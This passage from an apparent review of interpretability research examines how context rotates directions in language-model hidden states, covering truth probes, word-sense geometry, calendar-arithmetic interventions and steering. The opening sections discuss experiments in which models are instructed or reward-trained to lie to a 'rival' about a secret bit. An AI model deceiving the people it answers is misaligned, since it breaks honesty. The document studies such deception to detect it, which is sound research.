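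The hallucination control could in principle help test the answer explanation. The model's answers to the unknown questions are mostly wrong, so an answer direction should end up opposed to the truth there as well. Yang and colleagues instead find weaker separation and curved clusters in the later layers, which counts somewhat against the simplest version of the explanation. But the two groups contain different questions, a model that is guessing may represent its answer only weakly, and r measures how far the cosine fell, not where it ended. Their experiment with attention heads does not settle the question either, since by their own interpretation it suggests only that the lying and the rotation share a cause.

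A better test requires a direction to track the truth even when the model's answers are false. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built such a test around a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and reverse for a rival. Each trial assigns new letters to the two values, so a probe cannot succeed by learning which letter comes next. Jayabahu scored each probe on how well it ranked the rival trials by the true bit, where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfect reversal.

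In a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned through rewards to lie to every rival, a probe fitted only on ally trials scored 0.006 at the final layer, while one fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000. In a model instructed to lie, which is closer to the setup of Yang and colleagues, the scores were 0.015 and 1.000. So, as the sum of t and a predicts, a direction learned from honest answers can reverse almost completely while another direction in the same states still gives the truth.

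Two other models had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. Their ally-fitted probes did not reverse, scoring 0.815 and 0.969, as one would expect if reversal depends on the answer. But in Jayabahu's wider comparison, how often a model lied did not predict how its probe behaved.

A large limitation of the game is that the bit is in the prompt, so the second probe may be reading a copy of the input. Yang and colleagues mostly ask about facts that the model has to recall. When Jayabahu required the model to infer the bit, no version of the model lied reliably. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples. The result shows that a direction can reverse while the representation of the truth stays intact, but whether this also happens with recalled facts is an open question. It would be simple to check, because adding the honest and lying differences at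 each late layer, before scaling them to length one, would cancel a and leave 2t.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same ambiguity in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. When a user announced that it was "opposite day", the direction that separated factual from non-factual answers reversed. The researchers suspected that this direction tracked the behaviour the model treated as correct, so they fitted a new one on both ordinary and opposite-day questions. They found a direction that works for both, which fits the idea that truth and the expected answer are separate parts of the model's state.

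Yet the new direction still reversed for some questions during role-play. After a conversation in which the model had claimed spiritual powers, wrong answers about chakras fell on the factual side of the direction, while answers about general science mostly stayed where they were. Lampinen and colleagues took the states at a "Yes" or "No" that they had supplied, so the answer the model was about to give is not the obvious explanation for the reversal. But the model's own accuracy on the chakra questions had fallen from 78 per cent to zero, and a direction that withstands one kind of reversal may not withstand another. This is perhaps the best sign that context changes more than the final answer, but it does not show that the model still holds the facts and is turning their representations.

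A direction that encodes the answer may also have little effect on which answer the model gives. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, under instructions to lie, into sparse-autoencoder features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the choice between "True" and "False". Removing features on both lists changed 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features used only by the probe changed about 6 per cent. A large change in the angle of a probe or concept direction could therefore occur mostly in parts of the state that don't affect the answer.

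### When context asks for no answer

One way around the problem is to change the context without asking for a different answer. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed about 1,000 words in six phrases. One was neutral, "Thinking of the following concept", and the other five directed attention to the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or general knowledge. They studied 23 base models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For each word, they subtracted its state in the neutral phrase from its state in another phrase and called the difference a displacement.

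Different words move in different directions, but they share quite a lot of their movement. The reported spread implies that a displacement typically lies 38 to 50 degrees from the average one, whereas unrelated directions in such a large space would be about 90 degrees apart. The single direction along which the displacements vary most explains only 7 to 15 per cent of their variance. This figure can make the displacements look more disordered than they are, because variance measures differences from the mean and so leaves out the movement the words share.

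The distinction matters because movement that all the states share leaves concept directions unchanged. Only the uneven part can turn them.

Hu and colleagues find some order in that part. Displacements of concrete words stay closer to the average direction than those of abstract words (correlations of −0.21 to −0.41), and words with many close neighbours in meaning move less (−0.22 to −0.32). These correlations leave most of the variation unexplained. Words also move in related ways across models. The team predicted how a held-out word would move in one model by averaging the movements of other words in that model, giving more weight to words that moved more like the held-out word in Qwen2.5-7B. The predictions did better than both shuffled weights and random vectors in all three models they tried.

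These phrases do not reverse any answer, so the answer explanation does not obviously account for the results. The results suggest that context can rearrange concepts relative to one another even when the model has nothing to negate. But the displacements are for individual words, measured at the word itself, and nobody has yet used them to compute how far a concept direction turns. The deepest measurements are at 75 per cent of each model's depth, near the start of the late layers.

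## Third account: two senses of a word draw together while predictions separate

Scott and colleagues change the meaning of a word, such as "bank", and compare single states, whereas Yang and colleagues change the model's instructions and average over many statements. In all three models that Scott and colleagues tested, the states for the two senses partly move back together in the late layers while the predictions keep separating. On this account, the angle between the states can begin to understate the difference between two senses while the model still distinguishes them in its predictions.

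### Earlier measurements of word senses

Two groups had already followed ambiguous words through the layers, but did not look at predictions. Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024), in *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*, wrote 812 pairs of short Spanish sentences around 102 ambiguous nouns. The sentences in a pair usually differ only in a modifier. "Aceite de oliva" (olive oil) and "aceite de cocina" (cooking oil) use the noun in the same sense, while "aceite de motor" (motor oil) uses it in another. Native speakers rated how related the two uses were from 1 to 5, giving same-sense pairs 4.35 on average and different-sense pairs 2.11. The researchers computed the cosine distance between the noun's two states at every layer of 12 models and tested how well it predicted the ratings.

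In BETO, a 12-layer Spanish model, the distance between the two states separated same-sense from different-sense pairs best at layer 6, and its fit with human ratings barely improved after layer 7. The fit held through the last layers in models from the BERT and RoBERTa families but fell considerably in models from the ALBERT family. This drop does not by itself show that the two states moved closer.

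All 12 models are encoders, which read a sentence in both directions. Rivière and colleagues had to use encoders because Spanish modifiers follow the noun. A decoder reads from left to right, so its state at "aceite" is the same whichever modifier comes next. GPT-2, Llama and Qwen are decoders, which is important for the later work.

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, included decoders. They took 100 homonyms in each language and had language models write ten sentences for each of a word's two senses. Their disambiguation score at layer l is

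D(l) = [S_same(l) − B_same(l)] − [S_cross(l) − B_cross(l)]

S_same is the average angular similarity (90 minus the angle in degrees) between uses of the word in the same sense, and S_cross is the average between uses in different senses. Each B is the similarity between randomly chosen words from the same sentences, and subtracting it corrects for anisotropy. A score of 15 means that, after the correction, same-sense uses lie about 15 degrees closer together than different-sense uses.

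The depth that best separated the senses varied across the 21 models. For English words, the score peaked at layer 9 of 12 in GPT-2 Small, but at the last layer in GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL. In Llama-3.2-3B it peaked at layer 6 of 28, fell, and later rose slightly. In the three Qwen2.5 models it peaked between 29 and 39 per cent of their depth and declined in the late layers. For Chinese words, the score in Llama-3.2-3B peaked much later, at layer 23, but reached only 6.66, compared with 16.86 for English.

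Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in the older Llama 2, whose lower layers encode word meaning more strongly than its higher ones. Researchers therefore knew before 2026 that the separation of senses can decline in late layers, and they also knew of exceptions.

### Three distances at every layer

Scott and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. They started with 190 sentence pairs for homonyms and 97 for words whose meaning has drifted, such as "mouse" for the animal and for the computer device. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the sentences and the researchers edited them. For each model, they kept only the pairs whose two sentences led to next-token predictions that differed by a KL divergence of more than 0.5. This left 156 to 167 homonym pairs and 86 to 94 pairs for drifted words.

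Three measures show how much the two sentences differ at the ambiguous word in each layer. The state distance is the cosine distance between the two states. The logit distance is the cosine distance between the token scores the logit lens computes from those states. The KL divergence measures how much the resulting next-token probabilities differ.

The table below shows the homonym results for the first and last of these measures. Each cell lists the results for the early, middle and late layers, in that order.

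| Model | Layer groups | State distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0–3, 4–8, 9–11 | 0.069, 0.215, 0.167 | 2.08, 10.70, 16.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0–6, 7–16, 17–27 | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 0.14, 0.46, 0.82 (ranks) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0–14, 15–48, 49–63 | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 0.14, 0.53, 0.89 (ranks) |

The GPT-2 figures are means and the others are medians. Some KL values in the last layers of the two larger models were infinite, so Scott and colleagues ranked the values from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest). Drifted words gave nearly the same pattern as homonyms. In GPT-2, for instance, their state distance averaged 0.064, 0.188 and 0.153.

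Scott and colleagues sometimes call these changes "partial reconvergence", which is accurate, but "reconvergence" alone is a strong word for some of them. Converted into angles, the distance falls from about 38 to 34 degrees in GPT-2 and from 63 to 59 in Llama, and only Qwen shows a large drop, from 68 to 55. The late states are no closer together than the early ones in any of the three models, and in GPT-2 they are much further apart. Scott and colleagues write in their discussion that predictions separate most where the states are closest, but in their figures the states are closest in the early layers of GPT-2 and Qwen, and equally close in Llama's early and late layers.

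The statistics make the result look more certain than it is. The researchers set the boundaries between layer groups after looking at early versions of the curves, so the peak unsurprisingly falls in the middle group. For Llama and Qwen, they also used tests that treat each layer as an independent observation, although the 28 or 64 measurements of one sentence pair are closely related. The very small p-values are therefore less informative than the sizes of the changes.

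In GPT-2, the logit distance for drifted words rises from 0.101 to 0.290 and then to 0.410, even though the distance between the underlying states falls. The unembedding weights some directions more than others, and the two senses evidently keep separating along directions that affect the token scores. In the larger models, the logit distance does fall in late layers, from 0.65 to 0.55 in Llama and from 0.71 to 0.61 in Qwen.

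The other exception is Qwen's last layer, where the state distance rises steeply to 0.50, which isn't significantly different from the median of 0.53 over the rest of the model. Scott and colleagues suggest that the rise may be related to preparing the output. The model's prediction comes from this last state, after much of the reconvergence has been reversed.

The KL figures look too large to describe GPT-2's real predictions. A mean of 16.45 implies that the tokens the model expects after one use of the word typically have a probability below one in ten million after the other use, although continuations such as "of" or "and" are plausible after most nouns. Leaving out the final normalization would explain this. Scott and colleagues describe multiplying each state by the unembedding but do not mention normalizing it first. Without normalization, longer states produce larger logits and more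 extreme probabilities, which raises the KL divergence even if the angle between the states stays the same. If the researchers did leave it out, some of the steady rise in KL divergence reflects only the growing length of the states. The model's final predictions could still differ, but the curve would exaggerate how sharply they separate across the layers.

### What the model has read when it reaches the word

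Scott and colleagues argue that the state at an ambiguous word already includes the context that settles its meaning. In a decoder, this is true only of context that comes before the word. Their first example pairs "The bank of the river was muddy" with "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". The only context before "bank" is "The" in one sentence and "I need to go to the" in the other, while "river" and "deposit" come later. The longer opening hints at a financial bank, but the two states also differ because the word comes at a different position and in a different grammatical structure.

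Other pairs are better because they give a cue to the word's meaning before the word itself, as in "The glass pitcher holds water" and "The best pitcher throws fastballs". But "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" are identical up to and including "pen", so a decoder's states at that word must be identical too, and all three distances are zero at every layer. The same is true of "They have a cast for acting" and "They have a cast for healing".

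For all three models, both pairs passed the screening, which required a KL divergence above 0.5. The researchers must therefore have read the screening predictions at some point after the ambiguous word, probably at the end of the sentence. This weakens the objection that the large KL values at the word itself are partly a product of the selection. The selection was also mild, since more than 80 per cent of the homonym pairs passed. However, screening at a later position means that the averages include pairs in which the text up to the ambiguous word does not settle its sense, and no one has reported the results without them.

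Ma and colleagues' comparison has the same problem with decoders. One of their sentences begins "The lean wolves hunted in packs", and when a decoder processes "lean", the only other word it has read is "The". This could be one reason why bidirectional models, which also use the words that follow, separated senses better than much larger decoders did.

Grammar is a further complication. Many of the homonym pairs contrast a noun with a verb, as in "The soup can is empty" and "I can help you tomorrow". Different words can follow a noun than can follow an auxiliary verb, so the predictions would separate for grammatical reasons even if the model made little use of meaning. Ma and colleagues found that almost every model they tested separated the two senses of a word more widely when they belonged to different parts of speech. In English, this effect usually peaked at an earlier layer than the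 overall separation. A curve that averages homonyms that differ in part of speech with those that don't therefore mixes the effects of grammar and meaning, which may peak at different depths.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of the Pythia family of decoders, uses better stimuli, such as the pair "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". The cue comes before the ambiguous word and is the only difference between the sentences. Repeating the three measurements on pairs like these would remove most of the differences in position and grammar.

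### The same curve without a change of sense

Scott and colleagues ran one control for position, in Llama-3.2-3B. They compared matching words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The word has the same meaning in both sentences, but its position and role change. At every layer, the state distance was larger for homonyms than for these reordered words, and the researchers conclude that word order alone cannot explain the separation between senses.

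That conclusion is fair, but it concerns only the height of the curve. The median distances for the reordered words also rise and then fall, so the shape is similar.

| Llama-3.2-3B | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homonyms | 0.483 | 0.546 | 0.482 |
| Reordered words | 0.113 | 0.223 | 0.190 |
| Difference | 0.370 | 0.323 | 0.292 |

From the middle to the late layers, the distance falls by about 12 per cent for homonyms and 15 per cent for reordered words. So the late decline in this model does not seem specific to ambiguous words. It may happen to any word in two different contexts.

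Subtracting the control also removes the peak in the middle, leaving an excess distance for homonyms that is largest in the early layers and shrinks from there. This calculation is rough, because it subtracts medians from different words and some of the reordered sentences are odd ("She ate work before breakfast"). But the result agrees with a score that Ma and colleagues computed for the same model by comparing uses of the same word in the same sense and in different senses. That score peaked at layer 6. So in Llama-3.2-3B, the part of the separation that comes from meaning probably peaks early and declines over most of the model's depth. This still supports the claim that late states understate the difference between senses, but not the claim that senses come back together in a distinct late phase.

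Scott and colleagues computed only state distance for the reordered control sentences, not KL divergence, so nobody knows how far the predictions would separate after two uses of a word in the same sense. Some separation is certain, because "The cat" and "The mouse chased the cat" have different likely continuations. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the late rise in KL divergence is due to ambiguity.

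### Swapping states and zeroing layers

The researchers treat activation patching as their causal evidence. They copy the whole state at the ambiguous word from one sentence into the other, one layer at a time, and count how many of the ten most likely next tokens then match those of the sentence the state came from. The word must be in the same position in both sentences, which left 66 to 86 homonym pairs per model. The screening for these pairs was stricter, requiring a KL divergence above 1.0 and less than 40 per cent overlap between the top tokens.

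When Scott and colleagues swapped in one direction in Llama, the overlap for homonyms rose from 28 per cent in early layers to 73 per cent in middle layers and 95 per cent in late ones, and swapping the other way gave similar figures. The late overlap was 97 per cent in GPT-2 and 95 per cent in Qwen. They also divided the KL divergence between the swapped and original predictions by that between the swapped predictions and those of the source sentence. In GPT-2, the median of this ratio rose from about 0.1 in early layers to between 820 and 1,033 in late ones. They concluded that late states determine the output despite their similarity.

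But the design almost guarantees this result. A decoder computes its prediction at a position only from the final state at that position. Replacing that whole state after the last layer therefore produces the source's prediction, whether the two states are 5 or 90 degrees apart. A few layers earlier, the outcome can differ only because the remaining layers still use some information from the earlier words of the receiving sentence. This assumes that the researchers measured the predictions at the ambiguous word. They do not specify the position for this experiment, but only that position fits the results, because a swap after the last layer cannot affect predictions later in the sentence.

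The late figures therefore confirm that two states with different outputs differ in some way that affects the output, but they don't show how that difference relates to the angle. In the middle layers, an overlap of 66 to 79 per cent means that the state at the word already contains most of what the model will use for its prediction. The overlap of 23 to 34 per cent in early layers is no higher than the screening allowed before any swap.

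A test of the geometry would have to change only the angle. For example, one could halve the difference between two late states, restore their original lengths, and measure how much the predictions change. One could also swap only the part of the difference that all financial uses of "bank" share, and compare the effect with that of swapping a random part of the same size.

The choice of sentences seems less of a problem in this experiment. The paper illustrates the experiment with "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". Swapping the states at "bank" between these two could change nothing, because the sentences match up to that word and the states are therefore identical. But the pair in the supplementary list is "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money", and most of the other pairs there also begin differently.

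In a separate experiment, Scott and colleagues set the stream to zero at one layer at a time and measured how much each distance fell in the layers after it. In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing the stream in early layers removed nearly all of the state distance, while zeroing it in late layers removed roughly 11 and 5 per cent. In Llama, the state distance never fell by more than about 14 per cent, but the KL divergence fell by 95 to 100 per cent at every depth.

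The researchers interpret this as evidence that models reach the same result by different routes. They found no architectural reason, since Llama uses the same type of normalization, attention and activation function as Qwen but behaves differently, while GPT-2 shares none of these with Qwen and behaves much like it. They also did not test the differences between models statistically. The operation is hard to interpret. Zeroing the stream erases the output of every earlier layer, a far more drastic change than Lad and colleagues' deletion of a single layer. If the stream really is empty at a late layer, few layers remain to restore the difference between the two contexts, so a loss of only 5 or 11 per cent is puzzling. The experiment adds little to the case for or against reconvergence.

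### Replies to objections, and the use of late states in search

Scott and colleagues acknowledge that they report raw cosines, without the correction for anisotropy that Ma and colleagues apply. They argue that other research finds decoder states most crowded in the middle layers, which should make the distances there look smaller than they are rather than larger. They add that patching does not depend on geometry. That is true, but it also means patching cannot confirm a claim about angles.

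They also point out that a smaller angle does not necessarily make two senses harder to tell apart. A classifier trained on late states might identify the sense of every word correctly, even if the states for different senses lie close together. They leave training such a classifier to future work. Their argument that the distinction survives in a form that cosines do not show would be much stronger if a simple classifier could identify the senses.

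They note that three models from three developers are not enough to separate the effect of size from that of architecture. The scores from Ma and colleagues suggest that size can matter within one family, since GPT-2 Small loses separation after layer 9 and the two largest GPT-2 models do not.

Some search engines and other systems judge whether texts are similar by the cosine between their late states. If those cosines understate differences in meaning, these systems will treat some unrelated texts as related. Scott and colleagues suggest using states from the middle layers, or combining the angle with the model's predictions. They present these as directions for research and did not test a search system. Real systems usually average the states of a whole passage, and their developers have often trained the model specifically to compare texts.

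The *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), which accompanies software for comparing a word's uses in different contexts, cites this result as a reason to plot the separation at every layer, not just the last. Plotting every layer is safer than switching to a fixed middle layer because, among the decoders that Ma and colleagues tested on English, the best layer ranged from 19 per cent of the way through the model to the very end.

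## Fourth account: in late layers the angle carries the prediction

Scott and colleagues found that late states draw together while predictions separate, which would make late angles a poor guide to a model's prediction. Haim and McNamee seem to reach the opposite conclusion. On their account, roughly the first two-thirds of the layers process the context and the last third forms the prediction. In that last third, states that lead to similar predictions tend to lie at a small angle to each other, while their lengths have little to do with how similar the predictions are.

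They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In small arithmetic tasks, they altered the models' internal states to see what controls the answer. On Wikipedia text, they only measured how angles relate to predictions.

### Calendar arithmetic

A typical prompt is "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Twelve intervals and twelve starting months give 144 prompts. Haim and McNamee compare only the logits of the 12 months and take the month with the highest logit as the model's answer. This answer is correct for 95 per cent of the prompts in Llama, 85 per cent in Mistral and 70 per cent in Qwen. Different prompts can share an answer (two months from March is also May), so it is possible to separate what the prompt contains from what the model is about to answer.

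The input-centred intervention changes the prompt's content. To turn January into February at a given layer, the researchers add the difference between the two months' average states to the state at "January". They do the same with the interval words, in case the effect depends on the input and the answer both being months.

The output-centred intervention changes the coming answer. Here they group the prompts by the month the model predicted, rightly or wrongly, and average the states at the last token within each group. Adding the difference between two averages to the last token's state should push the model from one answer to the other. For both interventions, the effect is

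C = [z′(new) − z′(old)] − [z(new) − z(old)]

where z is a month's logit before the intervention, z′ is its logit afterwards, and "old" and "new" are the original and the intended answers. A value of zero means that the intervention did nothing.

In all three models, the input-centred interventions work in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and the output-centred one works in the last third, with a sharp switch between them. The same pattern appears in tasks about days of the week (49 prompts) and hours on a clock (144 prompts). Haim and McNamee place the switch at the layer where the effects of changing the interval and changing the answer are closest to equal. The switch's position, when estimated with a slightly different criterion, varies between tasks by at most 2.5 per cent of the model's depth, which is less than one layer.

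Some switch of this kind has to happen in any decoder. After the last layer, a change to the state at "January" cannot affect the answer, because no attention layers are left to carry it to the last token. In the first layers, the output-centred vector must be close to zero, because every prompt ends in "is" and the state there does not yet contain much that distinguishes one prompt from another. The informative findings are that the switch is abrupt and that it comes about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The agreement across the three tasks is weaker evidence than it seems, since they use nearly the same sentence and the same kind of arithmetic. It is unknown how far the result extends to prompts without a short list of possible answers.

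### Angles between Wikipedia passages

For the correlational part, Haim and McNamee used sets of a thousand Wikipedia sequences, with lengths of either 15 tokens or 500 to 600. Every sequence ended in a full stop. They compared the states at this final token, which is always the same, and separately the states at the fourth token from the end, which varies. At each layer, they computed the angle and the straight-line distance between every pair of states, then the rank correlation of each measure with the symmetric KL divergence between the pair's predictions.

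For the full stops, the correlations of the angle and the straight-line distance with the predictions both rise gradually with depth. For the varying tokens, only the angle follows this pattern. It is unrelated to the predictions in early layers and becomes positively correlated with them in the late phase, at about the depth where the output-centred intervention starts to work. The straight-line distance is either unrelated to the predictions or negatively correlated, and its correlation moves towards zero in the late layers. Tokens third from the end give the same result.

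The two measures can disagree because straight-line distance also depends on length:

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2‖x‖‖y‖ cos θ

Two states of length 10 at an angle of 60 degrees are 10 apart. Two states that point in the same direction, with lengths 10 and 30, are 20 apart. If different words have states of different lengths, and those lengths are unrelated to the predictions, the distances between states will obscure what the angles show. Haim and McNamee conclude that length encodes information about the token and its context that doesn't directly affect how similar two predictions are.

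They repeated the measurement on shuffled text as a control. With the words in random order, the angles between the varying tokens no longer consistently track the predictions, so the correlation in normal text cannot come merely from some pairs containing the same word. But a model turns its last state into a prediction by the same steps whether or not the text makes sense, so if those steps alone produced the late correlation, it should survive shuffling. Its absence suggests that the angle between two late states also reflects much that has no bearing on the next token, and that this part dominates when the text is nonsense.

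### Changing only the direction or only the length

The interventions in the calendar task changed both the direction and the length of a state. To separate the two, Haim and McNamee scaled all states to length one before averaging them. They then gave a state the average direction for the intended month but kept its original length. In another test, they kept the direction and changed the length to the average for the intended month.

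Changing only the direction of the last token's state changes the model's prediction in the late phase. Changing only the direction at the input words does very little at any depth, apart from small early effects in one model on the additional tasks. Changing only the length does almost nothing anywhere.

Near the end of the model, the new direction already leads to the intended answer, which makes the late result less surprising. The same applies to Scott and colleagues' swaps of whole states. The late result shows that the direction is sufficient to determine the answer, but not which part of the direction matters.

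The failure at the input words is harder to explain. Haim and McNamee predicted it because they expected angles to control the output only in the late phase. But at any depth, normalization leaves the next layer little to use except direction. Adding a vector at "January" works in the early layers, and can do so only by changing the direction. Perhaps adding a vector keeps whatever else the state contains, while replacing the direction with an average erases it. If so, the result reflects the difference between adding and replacing rather than between early and late geometry.

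The length-only test may also have changed the state too little to show whether length matters. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured the length of the state at the last token of varied prompts, three-quarters of the way through several models. Its standard deviation was about 9 per cent of the mean in Llama-3.1-8B and 7 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The length probably varies even less across prompts that differ only in a month and a number. If so, changing a state's length to another month's average would alter the state by a few per cent, and a similarly small rotation might also have had little effect.

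### Direction orders the logits, and length sharpens them

Haim and McNamee suggest an explanation for the importance of direction. With W for the unembedding and the final state written as its length times a unit vector, h = ‖h‖ĥ, the next-token probabilities are

p = softmax(Wh) = softmax(W‖h‖ĥ)

The logit of token i is then ‖h‖(w(i) · ĥ), where w(i) is that token's row of W. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens is

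p(i)/p(j) = exp(‖h‖ (w(i) − w(j)) · ĥ)

The length is always positive, so only the direction determines which token has the highest logit. The length multiplies every gap between logits, so it works like the inverse of a sampling temperature. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and their dot products with ĥ are 0.3 and 0.1. At length 5, their logits differ by 1 and the first token gets 73 per cent of the probability. At length 20, the logits differ by 4 and the same token gets 98 per cent.

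This derivation leaves out a step. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the same calculation with the final normalization included, as softmax(W LN(h)). The three models in the calendar experiments use RMSNorm, which (leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero) gives

RMSNorm(h) = √d (g ⊙ ĥ)

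where d is the number of dimensions, g is the list of learned weights and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The length of h has cancelled out. Two final states that point in the same direction, one of them three times as long as the other, produce identical predictions, with identical sharpness.

So the conclusion that direction determines the prediction still holds, and is even stronger, but length does not play the role the derivation gives it. In the last layer, changing only the length has no effect, because the architecture removes the length regardless of what the model has learned. The direction must therefore also determine how confident the prediction is. A model can become more confident only by turning its final state towards the leading token's vector and away from the vectors of competing tokens, so some of the turning in the last layers may change how confident an answer is without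 changing the answer itself.

Before the last layer, length still matters indirectly, because a longer state turns less when later layers add their outputs to it. Haim and McNamee mention in their discussion that normalization might favour coding by angle, but they do not include it in the formula.

Even with the correct formula, the angle between two states cannot fully determine how different their predictions are, because the unembedding is more sensitive to some directions than to others. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the normalized state has length √d = 64 (taking the learned weights as 1), so a 10-degree turn moves it by about 11 units. If the turn is along the difference between two candidate tokens' vectors, and this difference has length 0.5, the gap between their logits changes by about 5.6, which changes the odds between them by a factor of more than 250. If the same turn is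 nearly perpendicular to the differences between all the plausible tokens, the prediction hardly changes. Angle and KL divergence can have a positive rank correlation even when there are many pairs of both kinds, so the correlation does not show that the angle fully encodes the prediction.

### How late is the prediction phase?

Lombardo and colleagues found a late phase by a different method, in eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They trained a tuned lens at every layer, found the directions along which it corrects the state most, and measured how closely these directions agree between neighbouring layers. The agreement rises over about the first 20 per cent of the depth, stays roughly level for the next 59 per cent, and falls over the last 21 per cent. The ordinary logit lens shows almost nothing until this final phase. The layers then make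 large additions to the residual stream, concentrated in few dimensions, that align the leading token with the unembedding.

This independently supports the idea that late layers put the prediction into a form the output can use. It also complicates the division into context first and prediction second. After the first layer, the tuned lens already ranks the model's final choice first at about 20 per cent of positions, so the prediction is partly available long before the angles reflect it.

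The final phase begins later here than in the calendar task, at about 79 per cent of the depth. It also occupies a fairly constant number of layers, so it takes up a smaller share of a deeper model. The three models Haim and McNamee tested have 28 or 32 layers, so "the last third" may not apply to a model with 64.

The three phases are partly a product of the method, which searches for one boundary in each half of the model and so always yields three. Near the output, the lens has little left to correct, so even its largest corrections are small and may be poorly determined. This alone could reduce the agreement between neighbouring layers.

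### Equal-sized changes to direction and length

In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) compared the effects of changing a state's direction and changing its length. They either rotated each state in a random direction or made it longer or shorter, and to keep the comparison fair, both changes moved the state the same straight-line distance. For a state of length 20, a distance of 1 means a rotation of about 3 degrees or a change in length of 5 per cent. They applied the changes at every token in layers 8 to 15 of the 24-layer model Pythia-410M and measured the loss, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the actual next token.

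At a distance of 1, rotation raised the loss by 0.368 and the change in length raised it by 0.009, a ratio of 42.9. The ratio fell to 5.4 at a distance of 5 and to 1.4 at a distance of 20, where the predictions were already very poor. In the larger Pythia-1.4B, the ratios were higher at every distance tested.

This fits the view that direction matters more than length, although the rotations and rescalings are equal in size only at the layer where they are made. After changes of 5 units at each of the eight layers, the rotated states ended up 124 units from where they would have been, and the rescaled states 39 units. Normalization explains at least part of this difference, since it discards changes in length.

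The result reversed on grammar. Without intervention, the model preferred sentences like "The dogs run" to "The dogs runs" 89.5 per cent of the time. At a distance of 5, changing the length reduced its accuracy by 20.4 percentage points, while rotation reduced it by only 1.6. Vardhan and Teja propose that length encodes how deep a word sits in the sentence's grammatical structure, but the correlation between the two is only 0.14. The correlation falls to 0.04 when they alter the lengths, though random changes to length would weaken any correlation with it.

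The experiment's design may explain some of the reversal. States are lengthened or shortened at random, and the test compares the probabilities of two almost identical sentences. If one sentence's states grow while the other's shrink, the comparison becomes noisy for reasons unrelated to grammar. Random rotations in a thousand dimensions are more likely to harm both sentences about equally. That would also explain how a rotation that nearly doubled the loss, from 4.1 to 7.9, could leave the grammar results almost unchanged.

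The pattern did not hold in all architectures. The loss of OPT-1.3B, which uses LayerNorm as Pythia does, was also more sensitive to rotations than to changes in length. But in TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm as the calendar models do, changes in length did about five times as much damage as rotations at small distances. The type of normalization is not an obvious cause, since both kinds discard length, and the contrary result comes from only one model. The difference may instead arise because TinyLlama's states are shorter. A distance of 2 is a mild change for the states in Pythia-410M, which have lengths of about 15 to 25, but shortening a state of length 1.5 by 2 would reverse its direction. Vardhan and Teja also tested only the middle layers, so their results are better evidence that direction matters in general than that it has a special role in late layers.

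### Steering with the angle held fixed

Aparin and Gaintseva ran steering experiments closer to the late layers, intervening at 75 per cent of each model's depth in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The concepts were truthfulness, toxicity and, in two datasets, sentiment.

They first trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from the whole state, from its direction alone, or from its length alone. For truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the accuracies were 81.6, 81.1 and 53.8 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. The other models and concepts gave similar results. Direction was about as informative as the whole state throughout the models, not only in the late layers. This is compatible with the account of Haim and McNamee, who accept that early states contain readable structure and claim only that late angles control the prediction.

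To steer the model, they rotated every state until its cosine with the concept direction reached a chosen target, then multiplied its length by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2, which leaves the angle unchanged. The table compares steering at the original length with steering at 1.2 times that length. It lists perplexity, the exponential of the loss, as a multiple of its value without steering, and the gain on the concept in percentage points.

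| Target cosine | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, length × 1.2 | Concept gain, original length | Concept gain, length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.59 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.03 | 6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.72 | 7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.45 | 4.83 |

At a target cosine of 0.7, the longer states reduce perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and change the gain on the concept by little more than a point. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the concept and the length controls how stable the model's text is. But longer states help most where the steering is least usable, since a model with 84 times its normal perplexity still produces very poor text. At a cosine of 0.3, which achieves most of the available gain, length makes almost no difference.

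Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer state has more capacity for other information alongside the concept. This is hard to reconcile with normalization, which gives the next layer's heads and neurons practically the same input at either length. However, the extra length does reduce the weight of what later layers add relative to the steered state. After a very large turn, those additions may be distorted, and giving them less weight could be what keeps the text more stable.

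## Does the concept turn, or does the whole space turn with it?

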